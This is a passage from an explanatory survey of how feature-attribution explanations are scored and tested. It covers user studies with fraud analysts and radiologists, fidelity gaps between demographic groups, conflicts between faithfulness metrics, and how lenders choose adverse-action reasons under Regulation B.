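For each case, the screen showed the model's risk score, the raw data, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". As a control, some reviews had no explanation. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The order was random, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

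Differences between the versions could also come from the software that estimates them. To prevent this, the researchers trained the same kind of neural network to produce every version, and checked its output against reference values computed for that version by KernelSHAP with many samples. The network's top feature matched the reference in 80 to 90 per cent of cases for six versions, but in only 63 per cent for the conditional version and 53 per cent for the counterfactual one.

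The researchers conclude that any differences reflect the definitions and not the approximation. The check doesn't support that conclusion for those two versions, because the chart often put the wrong feature first. The two versions also had the largest squared errors, but the results table only ranks these errors, so we can't tell how large they were.

### Effects on the reviewers

The table shows the effects on people. The figures for accuracy and confidence are odds ratios compared with no explanation. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.5 means the odds of a correct decision, or of a higher confidence rating, were 50 per cent higher. Clarity is compared with the average explanation. Time is a multiple of the typical review time without an explanation. The brackets contain 95 per cent intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors.

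| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Time | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
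| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful improvement. If people were right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, the interval for the joint-marginal version would run from about 76 to 87 per cent.

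The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions clearly raised confidence. The filtered conditional version only just did, which could easily be chance given eight comparisons. Poor approximation can't fully explain these increases, because the network identified the mean baseline's top feature 83 per cent of the time. The explanations' content also seems to matter, because the uniform version looked the same on screen but left confidence almost unchanged.

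The choice of version seems to have had a small effect on review time, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say it had no meaningful effect. In their table, typical reviews took 16 per cent longer with the zero baseline and 11 per cent longer with the uniform version. People also found both versions less clear than average.

### What the automatic scores predicted

The researchers then tested whether automatic scores predicted how people rated an explanation, after controlling for case difficulty and the person's experience. None of the standard scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and the researchers reported that sparser explanations, which concentrate the credit on fewer features, were associated with lower confidence. Of the eight versions, the zero baseline had the best average deletion score but the worst average clarity rating. The filtered conditional version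 was the sparsest on average and had the best insertion score, but its clarity rating was second worst.

The finding about sparsity may be partly due to the screen, which showed only four features for every version, so people couldn't see how much credit the attribution had spread over the rest. Sparsity might matter more in a tool that displays all 54 features of a card payment.

### What the design cannot show

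Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Higher confidence without better accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but doesn't measure it, because the analysis doesn't separate decisions where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people follow 64 of the right predictions and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 76 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 72 of the right predictions but reject only 4 of the wrong ones, which again makes 76. Their accuracy hasn't changed, but they now follow 16 wrong predictions instead of 8. The audit's results are compatible both with this shift and with no change in reliance.

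Other experiments did find over-reliance. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Bansal and others, in which explanations led people to accept more incorrect recommendations but did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. It also cites an experiment by Jesus and others, where people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. Two of the researchers, Jesus and Bizarro, also worked on the audit.

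Five of the audit's seven authors work for Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software and shows explanations to its customers' analysts, so the company would presumably have preferred to find that explanations help. The private card-payment data are a more practical concern, because outsiders can't repeat that part of the study. Five professionals are also too few to show how eight versions affect professionals, or whether analysts would learn to use the explanations better over months of work.

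### Explanations that improved decisions

A study of whether explanations help needs a control group that sees the same predictions without the explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 87 studies that compared people working alone with people assisted by AI, and 76 reported positive results. These results support AI assistance as a whole, but the review found that explainability had both good and bad effects, as did telling users how uncertain a prediction is.

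Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, did use the right control. They gave 48 Siemens factory workers an AI quality score for pictures of circuit boards, and half also got a heat map of the suspected defects. They did the same with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without a defect or lesion.

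| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gain was 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). The workers became better at judging when to follow the AI. The radiologists followed it more often whether it was right or wrong, which helped because it was usually right. The published rates imply that only five of the AI's 50 predictions were wrong, so the last row for the radiologists depends on very few images.

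A plausible reason that heat maps helped here, while the bar charts in the audit apparently didn't, is that a worker can check a heat map by looking. If it marks a missing component, the worker can see whether the component is there. An analyst has no similar way to check a bar that attributes a large share of a fraud score to the card's country. Senoner and colleagues name fraud detection and SHAP as topics for future research.

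### The same attribution, more or less helpful

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attribution can become more useful without becoming more accurate. In the study, 421 people guessed house prices, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the six features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so one of their two AI models could use information that people couldn't interpret.

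People's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points (95 per cent interval 5.50 to 6.42) with that model's prediction alone. Adding SHAP values made no difference, as error fell by 5.88 points (5.47 to 6.28). A third group saw the SHAP values with highlights on the features where the model had useful information that people's own guesses lacked, and their error fell by 6.94 points (6.50 to 7.38).

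Guo and colleagues chose the highlights using Shapley's formula. They calculated each feature's contribution to how much the prediction could improve a decision already based on the human guess, rather than its contribution to the prediction itself. This required a separate sample of guesses from people without AI help.

Both groups with explanations saw SHAP values from the same model, so one group's values were no more faithful than the other's. A score computed only from the model and the attribution couldn't have predicted which group would do better, because the difference depended on what people already knew. The extra gain was only about one percentage point, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the task so that the AI would have something to add. With the other model, which didn't use the disguised features, the highlighted version reduced the error by only 5.31 points.

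### Does accuracy matter to the reader at all?

Good scores show that an explanation helps people decide, up to a point. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how accurate an explanation was. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an artificial peak or valley, and a heat map overlapped that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 more. Guessing would get half of them right.

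| Overlap with the correct stretch | AI choices predicted correctly | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

At 85 per cent overlap, participants predicted 62.5 per cent of the choices, too close to the result for perfect heat maps to show whether the small error mattered. At 70 per cent overlap, the error clearly mattered. Reducing the overlap further to 55 per cent made little difference, although a benchmark would rank the 70 and 55 per cent explanations differently.

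Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's choices. The heat maps showed them where to look, but they still had to work out what in those places affected the AI's choices. The experiment measured how well people predicted the AI, not how well they made decisions with its help. Every group had a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether a bad one is worse than none.

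An inaccurate explanation can also improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people tried to detect deception in texts. Highlights from LIME reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlights on random words. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so faithfulness can't explain their benefit. Perhaps they made people read more closely, or rely more on the AI's answer. Researchers therefore need to compare an attribution with a random version before they can attribute its benefit to faithfulness. Senoner and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but the content of their heat maps probably mattered, since the factory workers succeeded in overruling wrong predictions.

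Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, object to treating user studies as the ultimate test of an explanation method. Developers use attributions to find faults before anyone else sees the model, and a method that suits them may be useless to a patient or a bank customer. For example, a developer looking for the timestamp shortcut needs a faithful heat map, even if a radiologist would find it unclear. Biecek and Samek still want a measurable benefit, which for developers would be the faults they find and fix.

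## What can explanation scores show about fairness?

People hope to use attributions to find faults in models, including unfair treatment, such as a credit model that penalises women. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) distinguish between an explanation accurately showing how fair a model is and an explanation method working equally well for every group. A model that discriminates against women can still have accurate explanations for everybody, and a fair model can have worse explanations for women than for men.

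### A zero for the protected feature

A protected feature is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that decisions are not supposed to depend on. A model can treat groups differently even if this feature's attribution is close to zero for everyone, because other features can carry the same information.

Suppose a city's loan applicants are split equally between groups A and B. In group A, 80 per cent live in the north, compared with 20 per cent in group B. The model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for northerners and 0.10 for southerners and does not use group membership, so the marginal Shapley value of the group is zero for every applicant. Yet the average predicted risk is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 in group A and 0.14 in group B. The attribution has an MAE of 0 against the marginal reference even though the average predicted risk is 12 percentage points higher in group A.

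Conditional Shapley values do give the group some credit, as they did with rent in the earlier example. Learning someone's group changes their expected risk by 0.06, up for group A and down for group B. Shapley's formula splits the credit for this change equally between the group and the district, so the group gets +0.03 for everyone in A and −0.03 for everyone in B. The difference between these values is 0.06, half of the true gap of 0.12.

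The rest of the gap is in the district's attributions. The district's marginal value is +0.10 for northerners and −0.10 for southerners, which averages +0.06 in group A and −0.06 in group B, a difference of 0.12. If an attribution satisfies completeness with the same starting point for everyone, the differences between the groups' average attributions, summed over all features, equal the difference between their average predictions. An auditor should therefore compare every feature's attributions by group, not just the protected one's. The predictions already show the size of the gap, so the attributions only help to find which features account for it.

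Such proxies are common in real data. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to predict people's sex or race from the other features in four datasets, and did better than chance in all of them. For the data on law students, they then kept only the features that carried no information about race. Every model they trained on those features predicted the same outcome for everybody.

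Conversely, a large attribution for a protected feature doesn't prove that the model is unfair. Suppose an admissions test understates the ability of one group by 5 points, and the model adds 5 points back for members of that group. Group membership then gets a large attribution, but a model that didn't use group membership would be less fair.

Similar explanations across groups are also weak evidence of equal treatment. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) compares heat maps from a model that screens for diabetic eye disease. The maps were highly consistent across demographic groups, while the model's predictive performance varied considerably more. The comparison included only cases the model classified correctly, so it couldn't show what went wrong in the cases the model got wrong.

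People's impressions of fairness are no more reliable than explanation scores. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an experiment by Lünich and Keller in which students judged simplified decision trees to be fairer than explanations of complex models, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased.

### Explanations that hide the protected feature

The attributions discussed so far have been accurate, but researchers have also built models whose explanations hide a protected feature the model relies on. A score that detected such explanations would be valuable to an auditor, and Rawal and colleagues tested whether AXE, PGI and PGU can detect them.

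Rawal and colleagues used three datasets, German Credit, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime. Each model's decisions depended only on the protected feature. The credit models favoured men, and the criminal-justice models favoured white people. The researchers constructed explanations by hand. Some correctly showed the protected feature as the most important, and others showed an irrelevant decoy instead. For each decoy, a score passed the comparison if it rated the correct explanations above those showing that decoy. The table shows how often each score failed.

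| Score | German Credit (2 comparisons) | COMPAS (4) | Communities and Crime (4) | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGU | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 of 10 |
| PGI | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| AXE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

In two of its seven failures, PGU still scored the correct explanations above one of two decoys, and some of its other failures were by tiny margins, such as 0.481 against 0.479. PGI's total overstates how well it did, because the pass mark didn't take into account explanations naming features that were neither protected nor decoys. In two of the COMPAS comparisons PGI passed, such explanations scored more than ten times as high as the correct ones.

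AXE separated the correct explanations from the decoys by wide margins, scoring the correct ones between 0.955 and 1 and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.77. But Rawal and colleagues were testing their own metric on explanations they had constructed, and the ten successful comparisons reuse three datasets, so they are not independent.

The test also leaves out proxies. A proxy can get a high AXE even if the model ignores it, as the border column did in the fraud example. Suppose a model in the city described earlier refuses everyone in group A and accepts everyone in group B, but its owner claims that it decides by district. This false explanation gets an AXE of about 0.8, compared with 1 for the true one. It would get 0.99 if 99 per cent of group A lived in the north and 99 per cent of group B lived in the south.

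An auditor can still use AXE by writing an explanation that names the protected feature for everyone and scoring it. The score measures how well the protected feature alone predicts the model's decisions. If far fewer than 99 per cent of people get the same decision, a score of 0.99 would be alarming whichever features the model uses. But this check depends only on the decisions and the protected feature, so the auditor doesn't need the owner's explanations.

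### Averages that hide a group

Suppose attributions have an MAE of 0.01 for 90 per cent of people and 0.05 for the other 10 per cent. The overall MAE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014, which is close to the majority's figure even though the minority's error is five times as large.

This can change which conclusions are safe. In the loan example from the first section, existing debt raised the predicted risk by 6 percentage points more than a missed payment did. Suppose that gap is the same for everyone and the model has four features. An explanation is certain to rank the two correctly if d × MAE is below 0.06. Using the overall MAE gives 4 × 0.014 = 0.056, which suggests that everyone's main reason is correct. But if every member of the minority has an error of 0.05, d × MAE is 0.20 for them, and any of them could receive the wrong main reason.

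When explanations are less accurate for one group of patients, doctors can make worse decisions about that group. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name and the patient's postcode. For men, the explanations reveal this, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgment. For women, the explanations wrongly show that the model relies on fever and heart rate, so doctors trust it and make more mistakes.

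### Fidelity gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how closely surrogate models match the model they explain for each group. A fidelity gap is a difference in this match between groups. LIME and SHAP provide a surrogate for each case. The researchers also fitted two kinds of surrogate to whole datasets: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

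The table shows LIME's results with all the features included. The accuracy gap is the difference between groups in how often LIME's surrogate matches the model's yes/no prediction. If there are more than two groups, the gap is averaged over pairs of groups. The last column shows the gap in signed mean error, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel. All gaps are in percentage points.

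| Prediction | Cases | Groups | Accuracy gap, logistic regression | Accuracy gap, neural network | Mean-error gap, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | 2 racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

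The paper's introduction mentions gaps of up to 7 per cent between groups, but the gaps in the income results are much larger. Among law students, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the neural network's average. Overall fidelity was above 85 per cent for every model, so someone who saw only that figure would not have known about these gaps.

The majority group can get worse explanations than the minority. For the neural network on the income data, the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the overall average and 20.6 points below the other sex. With two groups, dividing the first gap by the second gives the better-served group's share of the people, here about a third. Men are the majority in this dataset, so they had the worse explanations.

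Small gaps need more caution, because an absolute difference is almost never exactly zero. The intensive-care test set had about 2,100 patients. If half were women and LIME matched the model for 95 per cent of each sex, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.8 points. The gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 points are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap of 20.6 points. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether gaps were above zero over five runs. If they applied the test to absolute gaps, the result adds little evidence, since five positive numbers are enough to pass it at the 5 per cent level.

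SHAP's gaps were always zero when it used all the features. Its attributions add up to the prediction, a property called completeness, so its surrogate reproduces the model's output for every person. The zero gaps don't show that SHAP divides credit among features equally well for each group. When the researchers limited the number of features, as a short bar chart on a screen does, SHAP had significant gaps too.

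Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who sees predictions and explanations. They estimated that fidelity gaps could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among the 60,000 people who apply to American law schools in a typical year. But they took the effect of explanations on decisions from a user study of a different task. They therefore assumed that unfaithful explanations cause harm and estimated only how much.

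### Why the sign of the error matters

Some auditors see only a surrogate and want to know whether the model behind it treats groups equally. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple result about it. Write the surrogate's prediction as E(x) = B(x) + ε(x), where B is the model and ε the surrogate's error. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

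$$\text{DP}_E-\text{DP}_B=\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0.$$

The surrogate's parity gap differs from the model's by the difference between the two groups' signed mean errors.

Suppose the model gives both groups an average approval probability of 0.60. The surrogate is 0.1 too high for everyone in group 1 and 0.1 too low for everyone in group 0, so its averages are 0.70 and 0.50. The mean absolute error is 0.1 in both groups, so a fairness check based on absolute errors would show no difference. Yet the surrogate has a parity gap of 0.2, while the model has none.

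The same errors can hide discrimination. If the model's average predictions are 0.50 for group 1 and 0.70 for group 0, the surrogate's are 0.60 for both, so it shows no parity gap. If the surrogate is instead 0.1 too high for everyone, all its predictions are wrong but its parity gap is correct.

So unequal accuracy and a distorted parity gap are different problems, as the table shows. The neural network on the income data has by far the largest accuracy gap, 20.6 points, but a mean-error gap of only 0.8. For law students, the accuracy gap is smaller, but the mean-error gap is almost five times as large.

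These are errors in predictions, not in attributions. Suppose the correct attribution for everyone in group 1 is (0.3, 0) and an explanation method returns (0, 0.3), while its attributions for group 0 are perfect. The attributions add up to the right prediction for everyone, so the parity gap is undistorted, as the theorem implies. But group 1's attributions have an MAE of 0.3 and assign the whole effect to the wrong feature. A low fidelity gap therefore doesn't show that attributions are equally accurate for both groups, since MAE against reference attributions can differ between groups even when the surrogate gets the parity gap right.

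### Four kinds of disparity

Dai and colleagues examined three properties besides fidelity: stability under small changes to the input, consistency when the method runs again on the same input, and sparsity, the number of features with sizeable attributions. They compared men with women on German Credit and a student performance dataset, and racial groups on COMPAS. For each dataset, they applied six attribution methods to a logistic regression and a neural network.

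Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference between groups. The paper reports no correction for multiple tests. With five trials per comparison, chance alone would produce a significant difference in at most about 3 per cent of comparisons, or five in total, so most of the 30 are probably not due to how the data happened to be split. But no single result would remain significant after a standard correction for 162 tests, because five trials can't produce a small enough p-value. Integrated Gradients showed a difference in a third of its comparisons, SHAP in 30 per cent and LIME in 11 per cent.

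One of their own results suggests that a disparity in fidelity does not always mean that the explanation method is creating or amplifying a problem, although they argue that it does. In a logistic regression, the plain gradient puts the features in the order of the model's weights for every person, so its top five features are always correct. On German Credit, one of the gradient's fidelity scores, which works like PGU, still differed significantly between men and women.

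The cause must be the model's predictions. Because the weights are the same for everyone, the noise that this score adds has the same effect on everyone's log-odds. The resulting change in probability is greatest for predictions near 50 per cent, where it is almost three times as large as near 90 per cent. A group with more borderline cases will therefore get a worse score even if its explanations are just as accurate.

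Dai and colleagues are more careful about sparsity. If a model uses more features for one group, a faithful attribution will be less sparse for that group, and forcing sparsity to be equal across groups would make the attribution less accurate.

### What causes the disparities?

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 cases and changed one property of the data at a time. They explained each model with LIME and measured the accuracy gap between the two groups. The table shows the largest gap they found for neural networks.

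| Change to the data | Largest accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |
| Training data cover only part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| One group is a small share of the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

The small effect of group size suggests that collecting more data from a minority won't necessarily fix its explanations. Similarly, when Balagopalan and colleagues used the same number of cases from each group to fit their decision trees, the gaps mostly didn't shrink. Retraining LIME's surrogates with more weight on the cases they had got wrong did reduce the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets.

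In simulations where a feature's effect differed between groups, neural networks had larger fidelity gaps when they didn't receive the protected feature. Linear models had small gaps because they failed to learn the difference and were easy to imitate. A small fidelity gap may therefore mean only that the model is too crude to learn how the groups differ.

Mhasawade and colleagues also used the income data, and their abstract reports consistent findings for two of these changes, but the detailed results are more mixed. Working hours relate to income differently for men and women, but the neural network's gap was slightly smaller without the protected feature (6.7 points against 7.8). Leaving out nationality also reduced the gap, whereas leaving out a relevant feature had increased it in the simulation. The simulation shows what can cause a disparity, but an auditor can't assume the same cause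 applies in a particular dataset.

Making the model itself fairer can make its explanations fairer by one score and less fair by another. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the law-student network, reducing its demographic parity gap from 14 to 9 per cent. The decision tree's accuracy gap then fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its gap in AUROC, which measures how well the tree ranks the people the model predicts will pass above the others, rose from 5.8 to 7.0. The explanations therefore became fairer for users who need yes/no answers, but not for users who need a ranking.

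Dhaini (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, later found disparities in language models too. Tests of attribution methods on five models and three tasks showed significant gender differences in faithfulness, robustness and complexity. These differences persisted even when the training data were particularly unbiased, so biased data can't be the only cause.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. Where faithfulness differed between groups, the explanations were usually less faithful for women and young employees. These differences arose from the values of other features, so withholding the protected attributes didn't remove them. The explanations also differed in which features they mentioned. For example, those for non-white applicants contained more assurances of non-discrimination and less about the secondary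 features in their case. These differences in content came mainly from the protected attributes themselves, and most disappeared when the language model didn't receive those attributes.

### What an auditor can infer

If an auditor changes only the protected feature and the model's output changes, the model uses that feature. Whether that use is unfair depends on its purpose, as the admissions test showed. If the output doesn't change, the auditor has ruled out direct use of the feature in those cases, but the model may still use proxies for it. A near-zero attribution is weaker evidence than an unchanged output, because the explanation may be inaccurate or built to mislead.

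To find out whether groups receive different decisions, the auditor should compare the decisions. Explanation scores and surrogate models are poor substitutes. Correcting a surrogate's parity gap requires its signed errors, which the auditor can calculate only by running the original model on both groups. The outputs from those runs are enough to measure the original model's parity gap directly. If there is a gap, attributions can suggest which features to investigate.

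An auditor who wants to know whether explanations are equally good across groups should ask for each group's score, its margin of error, and the number of people in the group. Before blaming the explanation method for a clear difference, the auditor should check whether the model's predictions could produce the same difference, as they did for the logistic regression on German Credit. Similar scores for men and women, and for each racial group, don't guarantee similar scores for, say, Black women. Balagopalan and colleagues left out such combined groups because the groups had too few people to measure.

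## How can a score be chosen for a particular use?

An auditor comparing explanations across groups still has to pick a score, and the scores often conflict. Shanklin and colleagues suggest working out what each score tests, then asking whether the person using the explanation needs to know that. They try this method on the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit.

### Three choices behind a score

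In their framework, anyone who designs a faithfulness score makes three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to run through the model and how much weight each gets;
- the assessment, meaning which model response counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, meaning how the separate assessments become one number.

In symbols, the score of an explanation e is

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr],$$

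where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. For infidelity, each comparison sets the original input x against x − I, where I is a random draw from the chosen perturbations. The assessment is

$$\ell(I)=-\bigl(I\cdot\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2,$$

and the aggregation is the mean. The minus sign makes higher scores better.

The table describes several familiar scores in these terms.

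| Score | Altered inputs | Response that favours the explanation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen perturbations | The output changes by the amount the attribution implies | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features set to a baseline | The output falls more when the removed attributions add up to more | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the named features | Large fall | One comparison |
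| Sufficiency | Named features alone | Small fall | One comparison |
| PGI | Noise in the top features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| PGU | Noise in the other features | Small change | Mean |

Two scores can use the same altered inputs and still rate the same attributions differently. For x₁ + 2x₁x₂ with single removals, infidelity was 0 for (3, 2) and 1 for (2, 1). Faithfulness correlation with n = 1 uses the same removals but is a perfect 1 for both attributions, because both assign more to the feature whose removal lowers the output more.

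### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness uses one model with four on/off features. With all four on, the output is 20, and switching off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the largest attributions.

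| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one of the two scores. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's output, so the model is not erratic. But a single reversal makes two scores rank-non-equivalent, even if they conflict only once in a million cases.

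### Incomplete or invalid?

Scores might conflict because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, because they share one idea but define it differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second of these. The eight scores they analyse are all used to evaluate an explanation by the model's outputs, which suggests a shared idea. But each score is defined as a different quantity, so measuring more precisely wouldn't make them agree.

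The first of these arguments is partly circular, because the framework covers only scores that use the model's outputs. It would exclude a score based on a rival idea of faithfulness, such as the view that a faithful explanation must trace the network's internal computation.

Shanklin and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on the framework. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and an attribution vector alone doesn't specify one. Someone could read (3, 2) as a forecast of what happens when each feature is removed, or merely as a statement that x₁ matters more than x₂. Faithfulness requires the claim to be true but doesn't determine what the claim is.

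Other researchers think some of the scores are just bad measurements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study of fidelity metrics by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". If so, those scores should be discarded rather than matched to a use.

Both views can be right, about different scores. Gevaert and colleagues got different values when they recomputed Sensitivity-n for the same attribution, which is measurement error whatever the attribution is meant to show. The validity of deletion with grey pixels does depend on this. The score directly tests what happens when those pixels turn grey, but an erratic response to grey makes it invalid as a test of which pixels the network uses as evidence in ordinary photographs.

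Under this framework, people can defend almost any score by inventing a claim for it to test. A developer should therefore choose a claim that somebody needs to rely on and state it before computing the scores.

### What a lender must tell an applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give a US lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action" (quoted in Cohen, *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*). A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

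*Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule. Under it, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

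ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how exact a reason has to be. A bank refused a mortgage because it couldn't determine whether the applicant's income would continue. "Insufficient income" would have been inaccurate because the applicant's current income was sufficient.

The CFPB gives two acceptable ways to select reasons for credit-scoring systems, and also accepts any method with substantially similar results. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

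These methods can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for credit history and 20 for utilisation, the share of available credit in use. If applicants around the passing score average 30 on each, the applicant falls 20 points short on history and 10 short on utilisation, so history is the main reason. If all applicants average 25 for history and 45 for utilisation, the applicant falls 15 points short on history and 25 short on utilisation, so utilisation is the main reason.

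Recent changes in federal policy haven't removed the duty to give accurate reasons. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew guidance that explicitly applied this duty to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation still stand. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, including the end of the "effects test" for policies that disadvantage a group unintentionally, but none of them concerns the notices.

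### How one bank's procedure selects reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a procedure for finding the reasons. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group strongly correlated features, such as the different measures of overdue debt.
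3. Take the difference in the log-odds of default between the refused applicant and the reference, and divide it among the groups using Shapley values with the reference as baseline.
4. Name the groups with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 25 per cent. The reference profile sets each feature to its 75th percentile and has a risk of 1.6 per cent. The table shows the contributions for two refused applicants.

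| Group | Applicant with a 29.4% risk | Applicant with an 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue debt | 0 | 4.476 |
| Age of oldest credit product | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |

A notice with two reasons would list credit age and inquiries for the first applicant, and overdue debt and credit age for the second. Without grouping, both of the second applicant's reasons would be measures of overdue debt, because two of those measures contribute 1.850 and 1.712, more than credit age at 1.565.

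*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, however, that a group's contribution doesn't identify which item the notice should name. If revolving credit counts against someone, the cause could be high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

### Which choices the law supports

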